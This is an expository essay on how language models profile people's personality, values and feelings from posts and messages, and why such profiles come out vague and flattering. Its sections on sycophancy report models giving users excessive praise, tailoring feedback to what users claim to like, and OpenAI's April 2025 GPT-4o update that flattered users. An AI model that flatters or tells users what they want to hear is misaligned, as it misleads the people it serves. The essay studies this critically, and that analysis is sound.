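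These scores probably overstate how well a model would do with ordinary users. Everyone in the study had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to show their politics. The model also had to choose between two parties, with no option for people who support neither. All the text was in English and from an American setting, where a car brand can signal someone's politics. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one may infer more from the same text.

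### Schwartz's basic values

Most research on inferring values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, explain that Schwartz first identified 10 values and later refined them into 19. They form a circle, like a colour wheel. Neighbouring values have similar motives, while values on opposite sides are in tension. The circle has four regions:

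- Self-transcendence covers concern for other people, equality and nature.
- Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity.
- Self-enhancement covers achievement and power.
- Openness to change covers independence and new experiences.

Schwartz's questionnaire describes people and asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 6, how similar each one is to them. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) gives this example of an item: "She thinks it is important that every person in the world be treated equally." A high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a value ranks high for the respondent, because some people give high ratings to everything. The standard scoring, which *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) follows, therefore compares each value with the respondent's own average. If Ruth gives equality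 5 but averages 5.2 across all 19 values, equality matters slightly less to her than her other values do on average.

This kind of scoring suits the claim that Ruth values fairness more than convenience, because the claim compares two of her own priorities. But convenience isn't one of Schwartz's values, so the questionnaire could test only the fairness side of the comparison.

In *KnowMe and ShareMe*, IBM researchers Gou, Zhou and Yang (2013) tried to infer personality traits, values and needs from the 200 most recent tweets of each of 256 IBM employees. Their program scored the tweets with lists of words that earlier research had linked to the Big Five traits, five groups of basic values, and "needs" such as closeness and curiosity. The employees also filled in questionnaires on all three. For individual traits, values and needs, the correlations between the program's scores and the questionnaires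 were only .05 to .2, although employees rated the profiles as somewhat accurate.

With all employees included, none of the three correlations was significant, but the study's abstract makes the program sound far better. It reports that the scores were significantly correlated with the questionnaires for more than 80% of participants. To get this figure, Gou and colleagues ranked the employees by how closely their two sets of scores matched. They calculated a single correlation for the best-matched employees, then recalculated it as they added the next best, until it was no longer statistically significant. This happened at 81% of the sample for the Big Five and 98% for values. Choosing people because their scores match will produce a correlation even if the program is poor, so the figure doesn't show that four out of five employees got an accurate profile.

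### Values in a post and values in its author

Even people find it hard to agree on which values a post expresses. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for all 19 of Schwartz's values. The raters agreed that one post, which said that not every disability is visible, expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility.

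Across all posts, the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was .20. The correlation between a person's ratings and GPT-4o's was lower, at .17. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on 600 posts that people had largely agreed about, that correlation rose to .29, so the trained model predicted a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did. These figures are low partly because of the measure. If two raters each see only one value in a post, and not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

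People's own values also affected what they saw. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would find it in a post.

These results concern posts, not the people who wrote them. Research on moral beliefs studies both, often using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Skórski's *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) is about detecting these concerns in a text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) sets the harder task of judging whether an author scores high or low on each foundation, using Facebook posts from 2,691 people who had filled in a questionnaire. If Ruth complains that the council has cut the only bus to a poor district, her post appeals to fairness. To infer that she values fairness more than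 most people do, a model would also need evidence of how often other people make such complaints and whether she cares about fairness on other subjects.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how accurately a model could infer people's values from their chats. They had 20 people in their twenties chat casually with Day, a bot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each person sent about 159 messages over several chats, usually spread across a few weeks. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. Its ratings of the 19 values matched the person's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time.

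A model can do well on the second figure just by staying near the middle of the scale, as in the interview study that counted near misses. Yun and colleagues also report a measure that corrects for chance agreement, on which 1 is perfect. Of the 19 values, scores were highest for humility (.48) and achievement (.41).

The reported overall correlation is about .58, but it seems to pool all the values together. If so, much of it could be normative accuracy, which requires only knowing how most people rank the values. With only 20 participants, the figure is also imprecise.

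The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. It also treated people's silence about a value as evidence that they cared little about it. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave him 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it, saying, "I just don't think about it." Another had rated caring for nature 6, but the model gave him 2. He was surprised that it had not connected his talk of meditation with caring for nature.

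Yun and colleagues also showed each participant two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, without saying which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. Some of the other five had reasons to distrust their questionnaire answers. One had misread several questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale.

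### Feelings and experiences in private messages

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model infers inner states better when it has access to someone's private conversations. The 80 participants were adolescents from a larger American study of depression and suicide risk. They donated about 2.41 million Instagram direct messages and had filled in eight questionnaires, which covered bad experiences with peers online, communication about mental health, social support, discrimination, problematic internet use, disturbed sleep, comparing oneself with others, and belonging.

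The researchers used only part of the 2.41 million messages. Because the questionnaires covered the past month, they gave the models only messages from the matching 30 days. They ran ten models on their own secure computers so that no private messages went to an outside company. All ten had downloadable weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several versions of DeepSeek-R1, and most were much smaller than the leading commercial models.

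Ding and colleagues tried four ways of giving the models evidence. In one, the models read the raw messages in batches. In another, they first turned the 25 most active and recent conversations into structured notes. The other two used a search tool to find relevant passages, one with the questionnaire's wording and the other with phrases people might use in conversation, such as being unable to sleep because of something. Searching with conversational phrases generally worked best. The table shows that method's results for each questionnaire, averaged over the ten models.

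| Questionnaire | Closeness | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication about mental health | 82% | .38 | .92 |
| Discrimination | 87% | .31 | .95 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 92% | .27 | 1.10 |
| Disturbed sleep | 74% | .05 | .74 |
| Belonging | 76% | .05 | .50 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | −.14 | .45 |
| Social support | 69% | −.22 | .58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74% | −.23 | .55 |

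Closeness is 100% when the predicted and reported scores are identical, and falls as the gap between them grows. Relative spread is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the reported scores, so a value below 1 means the predicted scores varied less from person to person than the reported scores did.

The models distinguished between people to some extent on three questionnaires: mental-health communication, discrimination and bad experiences with peers. On the other five, the correlations were close to zero or negative. With about 80 people, chance alone can produce correlations of around .2 in either direction, so the negative ones don't show that the models ranked people in reverse.

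Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to what messages can show. A message about suicidal thoughts is itself communication about mental health, and being insulted or blocked is itself a bad experience with a peer. But an offer of help shows only that a friend made the offer. The recipient may not have found it helpful, or may have received many offers because things were going badly.

To see how the models reached their scores, the researchers examined 204 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Half came from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. A trace isn't always a faithful record of what produced the answer. In one trace, a model cited friends who had listened and offered practical help, and it predicted 3.8 for social support when the adolescent had reported 0. In another, a model discounted several supportive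 exchanges and predicted 0 for someone who had reported 3.2. In a third, a model cited affectionate emojis and shared activities, and it predicted the maximum of 7 for belonging for someone who had reported 2.

Missing evidence caused errors too. One model found no message in which an adolescent linked anxiety to social media, so it scored the adolescent's problematic internet use as 0, when the reported score was 3.33. This is the same mistake as reading silence about national security as indifference to it.

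Models could misattribute even visible events, because the adolescents had written less than a third of the messages and the models had to keep track of whose experience each one described. One model mixed an adolescent's messages with friends' disclosures and predicted a score of 3.5 for mental-health communication, when the reported score was 0. Predictions were better when the model checked in its reasoning trace who had said something and about whom. In one trace, for example, the model left out an insult because it was aimed at somebody else.

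This explanation separates visible events from private feelings too neatly. The discrimination questionnaire measures perceived discrimination, which is partly a matter of judgement. The support questionnaire covers supportive interactions that the adolescent received on social media, which sound fairly visible, but some may have taken place in other apps, or in photos and voice messages whose content the models couldn't see. Some adolescents may also have misremembered the month. Ding and colleagues accept that self-reports are fallible, but argue that when a question is about whether support felt available, the person's own view is part of what it measures.

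Larger models might have drawn better conclusions from the same messages, and no one has run this test on the leading commercial ones. But even a better model can't recover a feeling that the messages contain no sign of. For social support, searching more precisely lowered the closeness of the predictions from 73% to 69%, perhaps because it turned up more offers of help for the models to misinterpret.

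### Low errors that carry no information

The predictions were slightly closer to the reported scores for comparing oneself with others (83%) than for mental-health communication (82%), but only those for mental-health communication helped to distinguish one adolescent from another. An invented example shows how closer predictions can fail to tell people apart. Five people report how supported they feel on a scale from 1 to 7, and two programs predict their answers. Program A gives everyone the average score, while Program B puts everyone in the right order but always guesses two points too low.

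| | Reported | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ella | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Average error | | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Closeness | | 80% | 67% |
| Correlation with reported scores | | none | 1 |

Program A has the lower error, but its scores don't show whether Ana or Ella feels more supported. It can produce those scores without using anything either person wrote. Program B's scores are further off for most people, but adding two points to each would make them all exactly right.

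The mathematics shows why a program with little information can do well by making everyone look alike. Let *s*ₚ be the standard deviation of the predicted scores, *s*ᵣ the standard deviation of the reported scores, *d* the difference between their averages and *r* their correlation. The average squared error is then

*d*² + (*s*ₚ − *s*ᵣ)² + 2*s*ₚ*s*ᵣ(1 − *r*).

If *r* is zero, this simplifies to *d*² + *s*ₚ² + *s*ᵣ². Any variation in the predictions then adds to the error, so it is best to give everyone the average score. More generally, the error is lowest when *s*ₚ equals *r* × *s*ᵣ, as long as *r* isn't negative. A program with a correlation of .2 would therefore do best if its predictions had a fifth of the spread of the real scores.

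The predictions of Ding's models for belonging and for comparing oneself with others had half the real spread or less. This narrow spread, which need not have been deliberate, kept the errors down without making the predictions informative. A test of a profiler should therefore compare its error with that of guessing the average for everyone, and report how well its scores separate people.

A written profile has the same weakness when it relies on statements that are true of most people, as the sentence about Ruth's doubts probably is.

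### Ruth's views on buses and fairness

According to the fourth sentence of Ruth's profile, she wants her town to put buses before private cars because fairness matters more to her than convenience. The first half of that sentence could be the most reliable claim in the profile. If she wrote in one of her five posts about buses that they should have priority, the chatbot only had to recognise her view. If she didn't, it guessed from her taking the bus and filling in a survey, and many people who do both also want somewhere to park. Ruth can easily find out which happened by asking the chatbot to quote the post and checking that the quotation is real.

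The claim about fairness has much less evidence to support it. Yun's model had about 159 messages from each person, on many subjects, and still missed some of the values that people rated highest. Ruth's chatbot had twenty short posts, and only the five about buses are relevant to this claim. They might show that she cares about fairness, but they can't show that she would put it ahead of convenience unless one of them describes a choice between the two. Her silence on other subjects, such as tradition or her family, doesn't show that these matter less to her.

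None of these studies tested whether a model can identify a person's motive, though the word "because" implies that it has. Ding and colleagues suggest that a system should separate what it observed, what it inferred and what remains unestablished, but they haven't tested whether this helps. The sentence about Ruth might then read: "You follow local bus policy and filled in the council's survey. You may want buses to have priority over cars. Your posts don't show whether fairness is the reason."

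## Why models write favourable and general profiles

Ruth's chatbot described her, without hedging, as a thoughtful, fair-minded person with dry humour and some private doubts. That description is pleasant to read and would fit many people. One cause is that a profiler with little evidence makes the smallest errors by staying close to the average. Another is probably that companies train chatbots to give answers that people like.

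### Thin evidence and the average person

A profiler whose scores have a correlation of .3 with people's real scores, about what GPT-4 reached on Facebook posts, minimises squared error when its scores have three-tenths of the real spread. On a trait that follows a bell curve, about 32% of people are more than one standard deviation from the average. A profiler that kept to the narrower spread would put fewer than one person in a thousand that far out, so it would call almost nobody an introvert or an extravert.

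Some models bunch their scores in this way. In the interview study, Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek tended to rate people between 1 and 3 on individual questionnaire items. On several items it had the smallest errors of the three models, even though its correlations with people's answers were often near zero or negative.

Turning a middling score into a sentence loses information. A score of 3 out of 5 for extraversion places someone near the average, so it is wrong if the person is really a 1 or a 5. "At times sociable, at times reserved" fits everyone, since even the liveliest person in an office is sometimes quiet and the quietest one sometimes talks. A chatbot could instead write that twenty posts don't show whether the person is more sociable than most people, but few users ask for a profile to learn that.

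Extending the finding of bunched scores to prose is an inference. The studies asked models for numbers and did not check whether models hedge more in prose when they have less information.

Staying near the average makes a profile pleasant as well as vague, because the average self-description is favourable.

### The tilt in trait scores

Positivity bias is a systematic lean in a model's judgements towards socially desirable traits. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) reports this bias in GPT-3.5, which scored 155 Czech writers on the Big Five from their texts, under four prompts. The model rated the writers more favourably on key traits than they rated themselves, except on openness, where its average was lower than theirs under three of the four prompts. The paper suggests that training on human feedback favours positive content, and compares the bias to the way people play down their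 friends' faults, but it did not test either explanation.

Other studies found that models' scores were skewed in different directions. In one of them, *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), models scored people based on how they interacted with AI characters in a game. The table compares models' average scores with self-reports. For neuroticism, a low score is flattering.

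| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Openness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz (Facebook) | too low | too low | – | – | too high |
| Marengo and colleagues (Facebook) | too low | too low | too high | about right | about right |
| Zhu and colleagues (interviews) | too high | too high | – | about right | about right |
| *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (game) | too low | too high | – | too low | too low |

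In both Facebook studies, the closest to Ruth's case, the models rated people lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness than people rated themselves. The lower ratings may even have been right, since people tend to rate themselves favourably.

The models inflated scores most clearly in the interviews. Roughly 100 people rated themselves high on agreeableness or conscientiousness, and the models put nearly 300 more in that category. But this sample's self-ratings on both traits were unusually low, which exaggerates the gap. The same study found the reverse on one item, having an active imagination. About 400 people gave themselves a 4 or 5, while GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama each gave fewer than 100 people a score that high.

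The game study attributes the skewed scores to training, which it says teaches models to produce socially desirable output. That could explain why conscientiousness came out too high and neuroticism too low, but it can't explain why agreeableness and openness came out too low. The paper explains the agreeableness scores better by noting that a player may cooperate out of kindness, calculation or caution, while the model's input shows only that they cooperated.

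*PACIFIC* (2026) makes a similar argument from different evidence. When a model inferred people's traits from their stated preferences, it identified every "high" trait correctly but only 0 to 40% of the "low" ones. The paper attributes this to training that makes a "low" trait, such as preferring routine to novelty, look like a fault. However, a general bias towards answering "high" would produce the same pattern, and for neuroticism "high" is the unflattering answer.

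### How models describe themselves

Models consistently describe themselves favourably. In November 2026, Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* described an experiment by the psychologist Sophie Körner and two colleagues. They gave personality questionnaires and open-ended questions in German to 70 people and seven language models, questioning each model ten times. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

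Most of the seven models are old, but newer ones have given similar answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, against human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models scored about 0.75 points higher on the four desirable traits when given twenty questions at once than when given one at a time. The models could usually identify a personality test from as few as five questions.

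These questionnaire scores may mean very little. If someone agrees with both "I am tidy" and "I leave a mess", their answers show a tendency to agree rather than how tidy they are. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separated this kind of response bias from the underlying trait in answers to a 300-item questionnaire from 56 models and nearly 21,000 people. The differences between people came mainly from the trait, while those between models came mainly from the bias, and the models' trait scores clustered near the middle of the scale.

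But this kind of response bias can't explain the models' answers to open-ended questions. When Körner's team had ten people rate the texts without relying on the questionnaires, the raters tended to score the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait, especially emotional stability.

A model that writes a glowing description of itself may not write one of Ruth. But in the same experiment, six chatbots also rated the texts, and they tended to score the human authors higher than human raters did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. Mainz University does not report which ratings were closer to the authors' ratings of themselves.

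### Praise in prose

None of these scores measures how flattering the prose is. A model could give Ruth an accurate 3 for openness and still write that she has "a rare and quietly original mind".

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how far the praise in written replies exceeded what the user had earned. They needed users and contributions of known quality, so they invented users with different levels of expected ability, such as a five-year-old and an engineer, and gave each a statement to make. Some statements answered questions in mathematics, chemistry or economics. Others were moral arguments or sentences that sound profound but mean almost nothing. The warranted praise depended on how far the statement exceeded what one would expect from that user. Excess praise was the praise in the reply minus the warranted praise, or zero if the reply contained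 too little praise.

GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 15.1% of replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. Rates varied widely by subject. Claude's was 1.3% in economics and 41.9% for moral arguments, where GPT-5.4's was 53.9%. Claude praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance."

The models also failed to adjust their praise to merit. Across cases, the praise that GPT-5.4's users had earned rose almost 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12 on the researchers' scale, but the praise the model gave them rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. Praise for insight was the most inflated. The first sentence of Ruth's profile praises her insight by calling her thoughtful and observant.

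Whether praise is excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two American teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged replies without any training in the method and agreed only moderately with the researchers. The test also differs from writing a profile. Most of the praise was for what users had said, and very little was for the users themselves, perhaps because none of them had asked to be described. Ruth did ask, so her chatbot had to evaluate a person, with no set of correct answers to check against.

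### How ratings become a reward for agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. The usual explanation for it starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training that works in three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score that predicts which one people would choose.
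3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

A small preference at the first step can grow into a large one by the third. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics, and a simplified case applies it to profiles. Suppose a chatbot can write a flattering profile or a plain one, and at first writes each half the time. Raters prefer the flattering one in 60% of comparisons. In the standard reward model, the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

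1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r* is an answer's score. A preference of 60% therefore corresponds to a gap in scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised version of the third step, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number *β* measures how hard the company trains towards the reward. The odds of a flattering profile thus become 1.5^*β*.

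| Training strength (*β*) | Share of flattering profiles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |

Nobody in this example wanted 88% flattery, and two raters in five preferred the plain profile. The result also depends on how often the chatbot wrote flattering profiles before this training. If it almost never did, there would be little to amplify, which is why Shapira and colleagues expect less sycophancy where a model is already confident of the answer. A model with twenty short posts has little reason to be confident about Ruth, so the reward can strongly influence what it writes about her.

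In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues provide evidence for the first step. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the AI company Anthropic's training data on 23 features, then tested which features predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, so training on their choices could discourage sycophancy as well as encourage it.

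"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a short correction 95% of the time. Much of that may be because it scores fuller answers higher, since the short correction gave no reasons. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the answer that agreed with the user, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

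The third step had mixed results. During Claude 2's training, two kinds of sycophancy increased: tailoring feedback to the user's tastes and repeating the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

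Shapira and colleagues help explain the mixture. They used public reward models to score answers to questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, 64 answers agreed with the user and 64 corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

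More recent measurements also link sycophancy to the later stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, at every available stage. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the versions that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. Further training also includes imitation of example answers, so the result doesn't show that preference ratings are the only cause.

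The same process could make profiles vague as well as kind. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them vaguer and had people and reward models choose between the versions. The reward models favoured the vague version more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of people on more than half the pairs. The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Their questions were mostly about language technology, but the suggestion fits profiles well. Ruth could more easily reject the claim that she prefers the workshop to parties than the claim that she notices more than she lets on.

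### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case of flattery by a language model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that the new version's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

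OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and the company released the update. The trial relied on users' ratings, their preferences and how much they used the model, so it favoured sycophancy.

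The case is relevant to profiles because a thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question. When the answer is a profile, that person is also its subject. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since they may believe the mistakes in their own prompts. OpenAI also says that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that they generally do.

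### From opinions to profiles

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts, opinions and arguments. Researchers have measured a modest preference for agreeable answers in human ratings, a similar preference in some reward models, more sycophancy after some kinds of training, and excessive praise in finished chatbots. The claim that the same training made Ruth's profile favourable is an inference, and none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would have one model profile the same people before and after preference training, then compare both sets with independent evidence about those people.

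There is some reason for doubt, because sycophancy takes more than one form. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three modes of it across 948 situations that put social pressure on a model. A program reading the resulting texts could tell the modes apart only 57.8% of the time, yet the model's internal activity separated them perfectly. Vennemeyer and colleagues likewise treat praise and agreement as distinct, since a model can praise an argument while rejecting it. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from giving in to false claims without changing how it compliments people.

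In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy, and found that the research did not evaluate how people perceive it. Ruth, for example, might see her chatbot's compliments as politeness and discount them.

### Roasts and requests for honesty

If a chatbot is too kind, users like Ruth can ask it to roast them or be brutally honest.

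Asking a model to be harsh changes the tone of a profile, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the inferences. Sharma and colleagues asked five models to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems, and varied what the user said about each text. For the same text, feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. A harsh profile written on request may therefore reflect the user's wishes as much as a flattering one does.

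A harsh statement can also be as general as a kind one. Here are four sentences that a chatbot might write about Ruth:

| | Fits most people | More particular to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | You notice more than you let on. | You take more care over medicine labels than your job requires. |
| Harsh | You put things off and then blame yourself for it. | You save your care for work and leave your own projects in pieces for months. |

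Both sentences in the middle column have a lift close to 1. The harsh one may be more convincing, because readers don't expect insults from a model that tends to flatter them. Some roasts are really compliments phrased rudely, such as "You care so much about getting it right that you exhaust everyone, including yourself."

Requests for criticism can still bring out specific faults that a polite profile would omit, such as the two frames that have been in pieces since spring. Someone could confirm these faults by asking Ruth's colleagues or looking in her workshop. But the benefit comes from the detail, which Ruth could also request without the insults.

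### Prompts and training that reduce flattery

The wording of a request affects how much praise a model gives. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to a user's statement, GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% and Qwen's from 20.4% to 37.7%. Claude's and DeepSeek's rose less. Any request for a profile is a request for an evaluation, so it may also increase excessive praise.

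Presenting the posts as a stranger's might help, since the models in Sharma's experiment gave more favourable feedback on text that the user claimed to have written. *PACIFIC* offers weaker support. Its model inferred traits correctly 85.69% of the time from abstract answer choices, but 54.50% of the time from a user's stated preferences. The two tasks used different material, though, so the user's presence may not explain the gap. Asking a model to reason step by step seems to help little. When Zhu and colleagues told models to list the relevant cues before scoring a person, Llama's inflated scores became slightly more realistic, while those of GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek hardly changed.

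Companies can also instruct the reward model. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, the model selected less sycophantic answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its core training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Retraining reward models has brought them closer to human preferences on vagueness, but not on flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that raters had rejected, rewrote them to be vaguer or more sycophantic, and trained reward models to score the rewritten versions below the answers that raters had chosen. The models' disagreement with people about vague answers fell by 22.8 percentage points. Their disagreement about sycophantic answers rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because they had already favoured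 sycophancy less often than people did, and retraining made them favour it even less.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. In the example of the two kinds of profile, the penalty would be 0.41, the gap that the raters' preference created. They have not tested this penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

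Penalising flattery requires a way to detect it, which is harder in profiles than in factual answers. A program can check whether an answer endorses a false claim about history. To check whether "you are conscientious" flatters Ruth, it would need a measure of how conscientious she is, and her posts contain too little evidence to provide one. Penalising every compliment would just bias her profile towards unfavourable descriptions.

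## The Barnum effect and its explanations

The chatbot ended Ruth's profile by writing that she sometimes doubts whether she has made the right choices. In the 1940s Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students identical reports that looked personal. One statement in the reports meant almost the same thing as the chatbot's sentence, and 38 of the students marked it as true of themselves.

### Forer's classroom experiment

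Forer, who worked at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles, once met a graphologist in a night club. The graphologist claimed to read character from handwriting, and as proof he said that his clients agreed with his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could win just as much agreement without looking at the handwriting. Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) calls the graphologist's kind of proof "personal validation", which means checking a description by asking the person it describes.

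Forer tested the idea on his introductory psychology class. The students had heard about his Diagnostic Interest Blank and had asked to take it. The test lists the hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes of a person's ideal self. A week after they filled it in, Forer handed each student a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same thirteen statements, most of them from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. He used a quiz planned for that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so nobody saw anyone else's sketch.

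Before he told the students about the trick, they rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics.

| Rating | Students giving it to the test | Students giving it to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 4.31 | 4.26 |

Later accounts give the sketch's average as either 4.26 or 4.3. These are the same figure, rounded differently.

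The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. On average they accepted about ten of the thirteen, but they accepted some statements much more often than others. The table lists nine of the statements in paraphrase.

| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to criticise yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You sometimes seriously doubt your decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
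| You like some change and variety | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| You seem controlled but feel insecure inside | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| You are sometimes sociable, sometimes reserved | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| You badly need others to like and admire you | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| You have a lot of unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| You have had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your hopes are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

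Forer compares such statements to saying that a vertebrate has two eyes, which is true but does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. Every statement had a lift of exactly 1 within his class, because he made the same statements about every student.

Students who marked more statements as true tended to rate the sketch higher, but they did not rate the test any higher. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch 2 out of 5, yet gave the test 4. Forer concluded that people accept a whole sketch once it matches their view of themselves to some minimum degree, and then credit the test. He thought overall ratings were more misleading than ratings of single statements. He also argued that personal validation works only if people judge themselves objectively and know what other people are like.

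Three weeks later, 32 of the students tried to recall their ratings. By then they knew about the trick, and many were embarrassed. Half of the sixteen who had rated the sketch 5 remembered giving it a lower rating, and no student remembered a higher rating than they had given. People who learn that a profile was generic may therefore underestimate how convincing they found it at first.

Forer's experiment had no comparison group. He did not give anyone a real profile or a deliberately wrong one, and everyone who judged the statements believed that they came from a test. His results show that a profile can earn high ratings without any information about the reader, but not that the students were wrong about themselves.

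### Meehl's name for the effect

The American psychologist Paul Meehl proposed the name "Barnum effect" in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956). He complained that psychologists' reports on patients were full of statements that fit nearly every patient, such as that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating to others. His colleague Donald Paterson had compared such reports to the work of the showman P. T. Barnum. Some later writers trace the reference to Barnum's formula of having a little something for everybody, and others to the line that there's a sucker born every minute, though Meehl mentions neither.

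Meehl's argument rests on base rates. Suppose that 90% of patients have a certain trait, and that a test is right for 85% of those who have it and 85% of those who don't. A psychologist who follows the test will be wrong about 15% of patients, while one who attributes the trait to everybody will be wrong about only 10%. (Meehl's own example uses a condition that affects 10% of patients, but the arithmetic is the same.) Anyone who wants to be right as often as possible therefore has a reason to write what is true of nearly everyone.

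A finding about a rare trait can have a high lift and still usually be wrong. In Meehl's example, 10% of patients are brain-damaged. A test detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 15% of the other patients, so only 37% of the patients it flags are brain-damaged.

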